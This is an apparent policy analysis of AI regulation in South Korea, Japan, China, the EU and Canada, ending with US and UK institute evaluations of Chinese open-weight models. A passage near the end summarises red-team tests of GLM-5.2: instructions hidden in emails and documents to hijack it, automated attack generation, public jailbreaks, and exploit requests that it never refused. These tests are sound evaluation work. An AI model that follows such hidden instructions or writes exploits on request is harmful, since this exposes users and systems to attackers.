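South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Article 4 extends it to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. This is about as broad as the EU's rule, but the penalties are much smaller.

Article 12 provides for South Korea's AI safety institute, which analyzes risks, develops evaluation methods and standards, and works with foreign counterparts. Like the UK institute and the US center, it cannot compel a developer to do anything. Article 40 instead gives the Ministry of Science and ICT the power to demand documents, inspect premises, and order a company to stop or correct a violation. If the institute finds a problem, it therefore has to persuade the ministry to act, although both answer to the same minister.

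The act's safety duties apply to systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, use the most advanced technology and pose serious risks to people's lives, safety or basic rights. The compute threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers of these systems must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and have a process for handling incidents. When the law took effect, officials said that no model in the world yet met these criteria. The duty to tell users that they are dealing with generative AI is much broader and has no compute threshold.

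A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it meets any of three criteria: total annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), annual revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won, or an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year. Smaller companies are still subject to the act, but the ministry has to contact them abroad. If a representative breaks the rules in that role, the law treats the company as having broken them.

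Companies that fail to appoint a representative, fail to tell users about the AI or disobey a corrective order can be fined up to 30 million won, about $20,000. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so a developer that ignored the law throughout 2026 faced little financial risk. A large company might comply anyway to protect its reputation or its relations with the ministry. DeepSeek suspended its Korean app in 2025 after the privacy regulator only recommended it, which suggests that this kind of pressure can work.

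### Cooperation in Japan, registration in China

Japan passed its AI law in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The law's main purpose is to promote AI. Article 7 requires companies that develop or use AI to cooperate with government policy, and Article 16 requires the government to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and to give companies guidance and advice. The law sets no fines, gives the government no power to withdraw a model, and does not require companies to appoint a local representative. Other Japanese laws, such as those on copyright and personal data, still apply.

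In an early example of this approach, Japan's Cabinet Office asked OpenAI in October 2025 not to infringe Japanese copyrights after users of its Sora 2 video app made clips of well-known anime characters. OpenAI had promised copyright owners more control a few days earlier, so it is hard to know whether the request made any difference. A government that relies on cooperation can act quickly and avoid arguments about jurisdiction, but it has few other options if the company refuses.

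China, by contrast, requires checks before launch. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 15, 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilize people, the company must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials can apply that description to almost any popular chatbot. By the end of 2024, the administration had registered 302 services.

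The assessment includes tests set out in guidance that the standards committee TC260 issued in February 2024. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 percent of a set that it should answer. Some of the questions it should answer concern China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse everything political.

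Chinese regulators can keep a foreign service out without its developer's cooperation. Under Article 20 of the measures, the Cyberspace Administration must have other bodies take technical action against foreign services that break the rules, which in practice can mean blocking them. Under the 2024 guidance, companies that build on someone else's model must use one that is already registered, which stops foreign models from entering indirectly. This approach is more effective than a European fine, but it depends on a national internet censorship system, which the EU does not have. The tests also largely cover political content, so passing them is poor evidence that a model is safe in the UK institute's sense.

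### The same model from two developers

Suppose a company releases a model that uses 200 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 40 trillion word fragments. The training took 6 × 200 billion × 40 trillion, or 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is almost five times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but less than half of South Korea's threshold for safety duties.

The American developer keeps its weights secret and sells access online. It has offices in Dublin and Seoul and a worldwide turnover of €20 billion. The Chinese developer has a turnover of €100 million and no staff or assets abroad. It posts its weights under an open-source license. Its free chatbot, run from Beijing, has 1.5 million daily users in South Korea.

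| Authority | What it can demand of the American developer | What it can demand of the Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents, employee-level access, risk reduction and withdrawal; fines of up to €600 million | The same, plus a local representative; fines of up to €15 million, but nothing in the EU to seize |
| South Korea's science ministry | Notices to users and answers to an investigation; fines of up to 30 million won after the grace period | The same, plus a local representative |
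| Japan's government | Cooperation; no fines under the AI law | Cooperation; no fines under the AI law |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Assessment and registration before any public launch in China; blocking if it launches without them | Assessment and registration of the chatbot, with the company's staff and servers within reach |

The EU's powers work well against the American company because it has an Irish office that can receive the Commission's letters and European revenue that it wants to keep. A fine of 3 percent of turnover would be a significant loss. If the Commission orders a withdrawal, the company can switch off access in Europe the same day. It could also leave the European market if it decides that staying is not worthwhile.

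The Chinese company has the same duties in Europe because its model is too large for the open-source exemption. It must appoint a representative, test the model for systemic risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office can download the weights and test them itself, but it needs the company's help to learn how the model was trained, the results of the company's own tests and whether anyone has stolen an unreleased version.

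If the company ignores the letters, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of its annual turnover, whichever is higher. Three percent of this company's turnover is only €3 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million, or 15 percent of turnover. The company's money is in China, however, and a Chinese court is unlikely to enforce the fine. Berlin's privacy commissioner decided against fining DeepSeek for this reason.

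The Commission could then demand a recall, but no one can recall a file from thousands of private computers. Nor could it easily act against companies in Europe that host the weights. The law firm Freshfields points out that the act's categories of importer and distributor apply only to AI systems, not to general-purpose models. A German firm that builds a customer chatbot on the weights is responsible for that chatbot, but for most ordinary uses it has to do little more than tell customers that they are talking to a machine.

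The German firm's position could become much worse if the Chinese developer's license excluded Europe, much as Meta withheld rights to its multimodal Llama 4 models from people and companies based in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market, a firm that builds the model into a product and sells it there counts as the model's provider. The German firm would then have to give the Commission a systemic risk assessment for a model that it had not trained and might not fully understand. The rule gives the Commission a company that it can realistically fine, though that company may be able to do little to fix the model.

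The Chinese company's own chatbot is easier to regulate than its weights. Because the company made both the model and the app, the AI Office has exclusive authority over the app under the amended Article 75, as published on the Future of Life Institute's site. EU product safety law lets regulators require internet companies to restrict access to a website when it poses a serious risk and no other measure works. This could give regulators in Brussels a power that those in Berlin lacked in 2025, when Apple and Google received a notice about DeepSeek but declined to remove it.

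In South Korea, the Chinese company needs a representative because its chatbot has more than a million daily users. If it doesn't appoint one, the ministry can fine it at most about $20,000 after the grace period, and would struggle to collect the money. The American company has to answer the ministry through its Seoul office, but neither company has to give the ministry a safety plan, because the model was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. In Europe, the same model would require a full assessment of systemic risk.

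## 2026: Canada, OpenAI and the division of work with privacy regulators

Canada had no law like the EU's AI Act or South Korea's AI Basic Act when it confronted OpenAI in 2026. Its proposed AI act had lapsed early in 2025, when the session of Parliament ended. After a mass shooting raised questions about ChatGPT, ministers had to ask OpenAI for information because no AI law allowed them to demand it. Meanwhile, four Canadian privacy regulators were finishing an investigation of the company under existing privacy laws.

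### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed eight people, including six children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT months earlier and had not told the police. She had played out violent scenarios with the chatbot, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026).

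O'Leary (2026), a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, describes how the company handled the account. An automated system detected it, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account in June 2025 but did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required before contacting the police. Van Rootselaar also used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

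O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may not mention the target, the means and the timing in a chat. OpenAI would have reported the account under the newer criteria. Some of these changes seem to predate the shooting. If so, OpenAI may have had a better rule before the attack but not applied it to accounts it had already closed.

### What ministers obtained by asking

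Solomon and three other ministers met OpenAI's representatives on February 24. He said afterwards that the company had brought no substantial new safety measures. In her letter two days later, O'Leary promised that OpenAI would set up a direct contact for Canadian police, point users in distress to local helplines, get better at catching banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds of its automated detection systems.

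In March Solomon spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that Altman agreed to apply the new criteria to cases the company had already flagged, and to report any that met them to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). This was probably the most valuable concession, since it could identify other users whom OpenAI had banned without following up.

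No law required any of this. Solomon's main leverage was the threat of legislation, and he told OpenAI that it must "protect our children or the hammer comes down". OpenAI's behavior fits Araujo and colleagues' view that fear of tougher rules encourages cooperation. But the company also had a reputation to protect after eight deaths, so the threat may not have been decisive.

### The Canadian institute's review

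After the March meeting, the government said Solomon would ask the Canadian institute to examine OpenAI's model and give his office technical advice. On April 10, he announced that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*).

Less than three weeks later he gave a different account. Narcity's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating* (2026) quotes him as saying on April 30 that the institute was still working out "the parameters of exactly what they're going to get". He indicated that the talks covered sensitive information about algorithms and described them as "probably a little beyond negotiating the info". No published report seems to have followed. The institute may have advised Solomon privately, but then the public cannot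 tell what it examined or whether OpenAI withheld anything.

The assignment was also an odd fit for the institute. Five days before the shooting, Solomon had told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that the institute brought researchers together to study the risks and safeguards of advanced AI (*Evidence*, 2026). In this case, however, OpenAI's software had flagged the account and its staff had decided not to call the police, which the culture minister, Marc Miller, called "fundamentally a human error".

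Testing ChatGPT from outside would reveal little about how OpenAI's reviewers decide whether to report an account. The institute would need information that only OpenAI could provide: the instructions given to reviewers, the number of accounts they saw, the share they reported and examples of cases they dismissed.

Solomon said on April 30 that the government had to "first see what's in there before we can regulate". But without a law, OpenAI could decide how much the government saw. Six weeks later, the government introduced a bill covering chatbots anyway.

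### The privacy regulators' findings on ChatGPT

The federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation of OpenAI on April 4, 2023, five days after Italy's order against ChatGPT, according to the Ontario Bar Association. The federal office completed it jointly with its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, and they published their findings on May 6, 2026. Each office applied its own privacy law. The federal law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), covers the private sector and lets the commissioner compel witnesses and documents during an investigation.

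The investigators looked at GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. They interviewed OpenAI employees, read the company's written submissions and internal evaluations, and ran their own tests. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) sets out the results.

The offices accepted that building ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose but found that OpenAI had collected far more personal information than it needed. More than 99 percent of the text for the first stage of training came from automated copying of websites, known as scraping. The sites included social media and discussion forums, where people reveal their health problems and political views, post about children and make false claims about one another.

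OpenAI argued that people had given implied consent by posting in public. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta privacy regulators rejected this. A company generally needs express consent if the information is sensitive or if people would not reasonably expect the use, and few people who posted on forums before 2022 expected their posts to be used to train a chatbot. Canadian law has an exception for "publicly available" information, but regulations define the term narrowly, so a page that anyone can open does not necessarily qualify.

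The three offices also found that OpenAI needed express consent to train on users' chats. They were less critical of the practice itself, because OpenAI separated chats from user accounts and filtered out some identifying details before training.

OpenAI had tested the accuracy of its models' answers on subjects such as mathematics and history, but not of what they said about people. One of its cofounders had said that the company's biggest worry before launch was the model's tendency to make things up. OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway because "limited evaluations" suggested that it was somewhat more factual and safe than other models. The regulators treated this as a failure of accountability. Safety institutes want to inform release decisions like this one, which the investigators learned about through a privacy complaint.

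Deletion was harder to resolve. OpenAI told the regulators that it could not feasibly remove a person's details from a trained model. Instead, it uses a blocklist to keep those details out of answers and filters them from future training data. It does this only if it can verify that the details belong to the person asking, which may be impossible for someone with a common name.

### What OpenAI changed

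OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but made changes during the investigation and promised more.

| Subject | Changes already made by May 2026 | Further promises |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A filter that masks names, phone numbers and other personal details before training | A notice to people using ChatGPT without an account that OpenAI may review their chats and train on them, within three months |
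| Accuracy | Web search with links to sources; tests of factual answers about people | A Canadian blog post that also covers accuracy |
| Access to one's data | Clearer replies to requests | Exports that are easier to read, within six months |
| Retention | Formal schedules for keeping and deleting data | Evidence, within six months, that retired datasets no longer feed into new models |
| Children | None listed | A test, within six months, of refusing to give names or birth dates of public figures' minor relatives |

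OpenAI must also send the four offices quarterly reports, with evidence, until it has kept every promise. This is a stronger check than anything known about the institute's review, because the regulators published the promises and their deadlines.

The offices reached different conclusions from the same facts. The federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, declared the complaint "conditionally resolved", meaning that OpenAI's promises would settle it if the company kept them. British Columbia and Alberta considered it unresolved. Their laws are more specific about consent, and they concluded that OpenAI had not obtained, and could not obtain, consent for the scraped data. Quebec accepted the company's promises on some issues but not on consent. The overview also lists retention as unresolved in Quebec, although the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* mentions only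 consent.

The position of the British Columbia and Alberta privacy regulators could affect many developers besides OpenAI, because most large language models learn from scraped text. If no developer can get the required consent, these models are unlawful in both provinces, even if developers filter the data carefully. But neither regulator announced an order against ChatGPT, so OpenAI could keep offering a product that both considered unlawful.

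Dufresne's more lenient conclusion is also open to question because it relied partly on the public's growing awareness of how companies train AI, which changes what people can reasonably expect. By that reasoning, a company could benefit from having made an unexpected practice familiar. He also counted the retirement of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in OpenAI's favor, but the company had withdrawn GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, long before the findings. The investigation took more than three years, and by the end it was useful mainly for the rules for newer models.

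### What each body could demand

| Body | Legal power over OpenAI | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|
| AI minister | None specific to AI | Public promises on police referrals and a review of old cases |
| Canadian institute | None | Some access, with the terms still under discussion on April 30 |
| Federal privacy commissioner | Can compel evidence, but needs a court to enforce recommendations | Internal evaluations, interviews and promises with deadlines |
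| Quebec's privacy regulator | Can also issue orders | The joint promises, plus separate recommendations on consent and retention |

Dufresne cannot order a company to comply after an investigation. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, he said he had asked Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, to stop publishing videos without the consent of everyone in them. Aylo refused, so he had to take it to court, and the videos could stay online in the meantime. He has told the ethics committee that the power to issue orders should be "a top priority for Parliament" (a separate extract on openparliament.ca).

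Even with that power, a privacy commissioner would be poorly placed to judge when a chatbot company should call the police. The commissioner can assess whether a company collected a conversation lawfully and protected it properly, but deciding how much risk of violence justifies a report requires other expertise. In 2026, no federal body had both that task and the authority to make OpenAI comply.

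### More money and a new regulator

The government's national AI strategy, published on June 4, 2026, included C$50 million to expand the Canadian institute, equal to its original five-year budget. The money is for tracking new risks, technical research and "transparent evaluations of AI models", according to DLA Piper's *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026). The government also proposed a certification program to help people identify trustworthy AI products. It planned to deal with the risks of AI through separate bills on privacy and online safety, and did not promise another general AI law.

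Miller introduced the first of these, the Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34), on June 10. It would create a Digital Safety Commission, with five members appointed by the cabinet, that could impose multimillion-dollar fines. Large social media platforms and major chatbots would have a legal duty of care, which they would meet by carrying out a digital safety plan, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Most of the public debate has been about the bill's ban on social media accounts for children under 16.

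Five days later Solomon introduced Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. The bill would rename the new body the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission and give it responsibility for privacy in the private sector. Dufresne's office would keep only its oversight of how the federal government handles personal information.

C-36 would let the commission issue orders and impose penalties, powers that Dufresne lacks. The penalties could reach C$10 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For certain offenses the limit would be C$25 million or 5 percent, according to Gowling WLG. The bill also covers automated decisions and would let people ask a company to delete their personal information, including deepfakes of them.

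Neither change would give the institute legal powers, though it would have more money for testing. The new commission would have the authority to act on problems. How well the two worked together would depend on what they could share with each other.

### The dispute over the Privacy Commissioner's role

Officials said that one body should handle both privacy and technology regulation because the two overlap so much. They gave the example of children's data, where a platform's design determines both what a child sees and what the company learns about the child (Taylor, 2026, *Carney government hands new privacy provisions to yet-to-be-established digital regulator*). They also wanted people to have one place to take complaints about a company (The Canadian Press, 2026). Tumbler Ridge gives this argument some support, since the regulator of ChatGPT's safety plan would also enforce the rules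 on its chat records and could settle conflicts between the two in a single decision.

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, raises the most detailed objections in *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator* (2026). He points out that the Privacy Commissioner is an agent of Parliament, confirmed by both houses and reporting directly to them, whereas the cabinet would choose the new privacy head from among the commission's members, most of whom would work on online content. Privacy law also covers banks, airlines and shops, whose problems may have nothing to do with chatbots. The EU lets personal data flow freely to Canada partly because an independent authority protects it there, and Geist asks whether the change would put that arrangement at risk.

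David Loukidelis, a former privacy commissioner of British Columbia, also opposes the transfer, which Law Bytes' *Episode 275* describes as unnecessarily risky. The campaign group OpenMedia has asked Parliament to strengthen the new commission's independence (Schuler, in *OpenMedia to CHPC*).

Independence matters especially for foreign models. A cabinet trying to attract investment from an American AI company, or avoid a trade dispute with Washington, may want its regulator to be lenient with the company. A regulator that answers to Parliament is better protected from that pressure. However, Dufresne's independence did not give him the power to enforce his findings. Parliament could give his office that power without moving its work elsewhere.

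Dufresne has been more restrained. In February he told the ethics committee that AI rules should rest on modernized privacy law, according to Carters' *AI Regulation Must Be Anchored in Privacy Law, says Privacy Commissioner* (2026). When C-36 appeared, he welcomed its recognition of privacy as a fundamental right, its protections for children and its stronger enforcement powers. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36* (2026), he noted the loss of his private-sector role without objecting and said he would give Parliament his recommendations later.

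The new commission would take on a heavy workload. Complaints under PIPEDA rose 109 percent in a year to 3,044, and businesses reported almost 700 data breaches affecting more than 20 million Canadians, according to MLT Aikins' *Canada’s new AI strategy and OPC Annual Report*. If the commission also had to approve safety plans for the largest platforms, it might struggle to give enough attention to an investigation like the one into ChatGPT.

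### Where the bills stand

On December 5, 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left on Bill C-34 and was due to consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass in some form. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, wants it to state that safety plans must cover addictive design and "interactive safeguards", among other things. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, complains that the bill leaves dozens of important issues to later regulations, so chatbot companies do not yet know exactly what they would have to do.

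C-36 has moved more slowly. It was awaiting second-reading debate in July, according to the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), and does not appear to have advanced since. The Canadian Press counts it as the Liberal government's third attempt to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules, after bills in 2020 and 2023 failed to become law.

Officials expected that, if the bills passed, the commission would need 18 months or more to become fully operational, although the government could bring some rules into force earlier. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) puts the likely start of the new privacy law at about 2030. Until then, Canada will presumably have to rely on Dufresne's existing powers and OpenAI's promises.

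### Other ways to connect testers and privacy regulators

Singapore comes closest to having one agency that both tests AI systems and enforces privacy law. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has included the Personal Data Protection Commission since 2016, and the two launched AI Verify, a toolkit for testing AI systems, in 2022. IMDA also helped fund the university center that became Singapore's AI safety institute. Staff for both tasks can therefore work under the same management. But IMDA also promotes the digital industry, so its privacy regulator is less independent than Canada's.

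Geist could find no democratic peer of Canada where one regulator enforces privacy law and polices online harms. Singapore is a partial exception, since IMDA has enforced an online safety code as well as privacy rules, but Geist may not consider Singapore a peer. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office handles privacy and Ofcom handles online safety, and they issue joint statements on overlapping issues such as age checks. Australia's privacy and online safety regulators signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2026.

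These agreements connect regulators to each other, which is easier than connecting a regulator to a tester. Britain's privacy, communications, competition and financial regulators also coordinate through a joint forum, but the UK institute is not a member. In South Korea, the Personal Information Protection Commission, which investigated DeepSeek, is separate from both the safety institute and the science ministry. Separation protects a privacy regulator from ministers' influence, but someone then has to decide when a test result is relevant to a privacy case and pass it on.

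The EU put some cooperation between regulators into law. Under Article 77 of the AI Act as passed in 2024, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documents that the act requires for high-risk AI systems. If the documents do not show whether someone has broken the law, these bodies can ask the authority supervising the system to organize a technical test. A privacy regulator without engineers could use this to get information that no company had volunteered. But the provision does not cover general-purpose models.

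For Canada, a legal duty like this might be more useful than a merger. If the new commission could require a chatbot company to take part in a test and ask the institute to run it, the institute would not have to negotiate for access and the commission would not need its own laboratory. According to the Department of Justice Canada, C-36 would allow the commission to share information with certain other federal regulators, provincial counterparts and foreign states under specified conditions. The institute is not a regulator, so it might not be covered.

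### Chat records and test data

Privacy regulators generally want companies to collect less data and delete it sooner. Ministers wanted OpenAI to watch for violent users, recognize them when they returned and recheck old cases, all of which require keeping some records. OpenAI faced both demands in the same spring. The regulators had approved of separating chats from accounts before training, but the police can act on a chat only if someone can connect it to a person.

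These aims are compatible if a company keeps separate records for separate purposes. It could strip names from the chats it uses for training and keep a restricted file on users it has banned for violence. Canadian privacy law lets companies disclose information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, so it probably would not have prevented OpenAI from calling the police in June 2025 if the company's reviewers had judged the danger imminent.

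The harder question is how many innocent people a company should report. Suppose a chatbot has ten million users, ten of whom are planning an attack. An automated system flags nine of the ten, and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other users, or about 10,000 people. If human reviewers dismiss 99 percent of the false alerts and none of the correct ones, the police receive about 109 reports, of which about 100 concern people who were planning nothing. The reviewers have also read the private conversations of about 10,000 innocent users. A looser threshold might catch the tenth attacker, but reviewers would read more innocent users' conversations and the police would receive more false reports.

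An outside tester would need to find out the real error rates, and the institute could do some of this without using anyone's personal data. It could write several hundred fictional conversations, have police and mental health experts decide which ones should be reported, and run them through OpenAI's detection system and review process. OpenAI would have reason to keep the detailed results confidential, since people could use them to avoid detection, but the institute could publish the overall error rates.

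The institute would need a sample of real cases to see how OpenAI had treated actual users, because fictional chats would not show this. Removing names may not be enough to conceal someone's identity when they describe their school or family. Giving such records to an office inside a government department would also alarm people who had confided in a chatbot. Dufresne's office would still have a role even if C-36 passed, because it would continue to oversee how federal bodies handle personal information.

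The privacy commissioner has already raised similar concerns about Bill C-22, on the authorities' access to private data. *Privacy commissioner says Bill C-22 must change to protect Canadians* (Nichols, 2026) reports that he wants the bill to incorporate the principles of necessity and proportionality. Applied to the institute, those principles would favor starting with fictional chats and requesting real ones only for questions the fictional ones cannot answer.

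## 2026: measuring how far Chinese open-weight models lag

On May 1, 2026, the US center, CAISI, announced that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, meaning the best publicly available models, which were American. CAISI was able to test the Chinese model without asking anyone for access because DeepSeek had published its weights. Canada's institute, by contrast, spent that spring negotiating over what OpenAI would show it.

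Once an open-weight model reaches a dangerous level of skill, anyone can use it without the safeguards of a hosted model, so the UK institute treats the lag as preparation time for people who defend computer networks. Tests don't measure the lag in months directly, so testers count the tasks each model solves, turn the counts into scores, and work out when American models first reached the Chinese model's score.

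### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The center tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Average percentage scores would be hard to compare over time, because testers replace old benchmarks as models master them. The research firm SemiAnalysis deals with this by setting the best result of each era to 100 and scoring other models relative to it. The center instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, with models in place of students and tasks in place of exam questions.

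In the center's version, the probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^(δⱼ − θᵢ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it.

The center estimates abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit its record of which models solved which tasks. This lets it compare models that were not tested on the same tasks. Suppose an old model solves half of an old benchmark, and a newer model solves 90 percent of that benchmark and half of a harder one. On the old tasks, the newer model's odds of success are 9 to 1 and the old model's are even, so the newer model's ability is higher by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. The new tasks must be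 harder than the old ones by the same amount. A third model that solves half of the new benchmark gets the same ability score as the newer model, even if it was never tested on the old benchmark.

The center publishes abilities on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where a 200-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by about three and a 400-point difference by ten. If one model solves half the tasks of some difficulty, its odds are 1 to 1, and a model 200 points lower has odds of 1 to 3 and solves a quarter of them. On easier tasks, where the stronger model solves 90 percent, its odds are 9 to 1. The weaker model's odds are then 3 to 1, so it solves 75 percent.

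V4 Pro scored 800 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, so the example describes those two models almost exactly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, or 460 points above V4 Pro, which multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

### From points to months

The simplest way to measure the lag is to find an American model with the same score and count the months since its release. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

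The center also drew a trend line for each country and found the American line roughly eight months ahead. Its July report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 explains that each line uses only models that beat every earlier model from the same country. The lines start with the release of OpenAI's o1, when leading models began to reason at length before answering.

Trend lines give the lag as the gap in points divided by the points the American line gains each month. If GPT-5 was at about V4 Pro's level in August 2025, the American frontier gained roughly 200 points by the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, or 33 a month. At that pace, V4 Pro's margin of error of 28 points either way corresponds to a little under a month. GPT-5's own score is also uncertain, so "about eight months" could easily be seven or nine.

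The frontier's pace also changes. GPT-5.5 came out about two months after Opus 4.6 and scored 261 points higher. If the frontier had always moved that fast, a 200-point gap would have meant a lag of less than two months instead of six.

### Why DeepSeek's own figure was two months

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The center's scores show how DeepSeek could reach a conclusion so different from the center's. The table gives the percentage each model solved on each benchmark and includes GLM-5.2, from the July report, for comparison.

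| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 39 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 81 | 79 | 74 | 75 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language; unpublished) | 78 | 60 | 44 | 42 |
| FrontierScience (expert-level science) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 75 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96 | 91 | 90 | 91 |
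| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning; unpublished set) | 79 | 63 | 46 | – |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics contest) | 100 | 92 | 97 | 99 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics contest) | 96 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics contest) | 99 | 94 | 96 | 98 |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and trailed it by one point on a fifth. Taken alone, the science and mathematics results support DeepSeek's assessment. V4 Pro trailed by 14 to 17 points on only three benchmarks: the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

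Those three weigh heavily in the overall score because the center weights all domains equally. V4 Pro's result for abstract reasoning came from ARC-AGI-2 alone, while three contests shared the weight for mathematics. The contests also barely separate the models. PUMaC has 55 problems, so one problem is worth almost two points, and the models in the table scored within one point of each other.

Two of the three benchmarks where V4 Pro did badly are unpublished. This suggests that some of its good results came from training data that contained public benchmark questions or very similar ones. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models lagging by roughly eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones. But V4 Pro also did badly on the center's hacking benchmark, which was built from public challenges. It may instead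 be weaker at long tasks that require it to use tools and correct its own mistakes.

To treat V4 Pro fairly, the center used DeepSeek's recommended settings. It also reproduced the company's published GPQA-Diamond score to check that it had installed the model correctly. V4 Pro's hacking score is less certain than its other scores because the center estimated it from a subset of the 285 challenges.

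### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on July 8 and published it on July 17, a month after the release. The center had taken more than eight months to publish its results for DeepSeek's R1.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and Opus 4.6, from February, in hacking. The lag was therefore about six months overall and four months in hacking. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored 42 percent on PortBench, well below Opus 4.6.

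The scores in these reports give little support for the conclusion that China had closed two months of the gap since May. On the seven benchmarks outside hacking that were used to test both Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were never much more than two points apart. GLM-5.2 was better at hacking, but the center had also changed its method. The July report contains no results for abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had done poorly, so part of the apparent progress may come from dropping that domain.

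The center used a custom prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics contests. Without it, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower, so an evaluator who had not looked for the prompt would have underestimated the model.

GLM-5.2 did better on security than earlier Chinese models. In a simulated office, the center hid instructions in emails, calendar events and documents to get the model to carry out four malicious tasks. All 31 of the center's public hijacking attacks failed. The center then used software that writes a new attack, checks the model's response and tries again. GLM-5.2 resisted this longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the American models.

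For the safeguards test, the center wrote 30 openly malicious hacking requests and tried 30 public jailbreaks. It measured whether the model answered and how much relevant detail each answer contained, because a jailbreak can get past a refusal and still produce something useless. The best jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in GLM-5.2's answers. The center also asked for working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) without any malicious wording, as a competent criminal presumably would, and the model never refused in ten tasks of up to 300 turns each.

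GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. The center did not check whether those answers were correct, so the results measure how readily the model answers more than how useful it would be to someone making a weapon.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, and promised the weights by July 27. On July 23, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of its hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They wrote that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of tests.

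One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, then builds the most powerful attack it can. The news site The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. GLM-5.2 had scored 21 percent on the same benchmark in the July 17 report, so differences of a few points may mean little.

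The gap was widest at the top of the benchmark's scale, where an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The best American models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 reached it for none.

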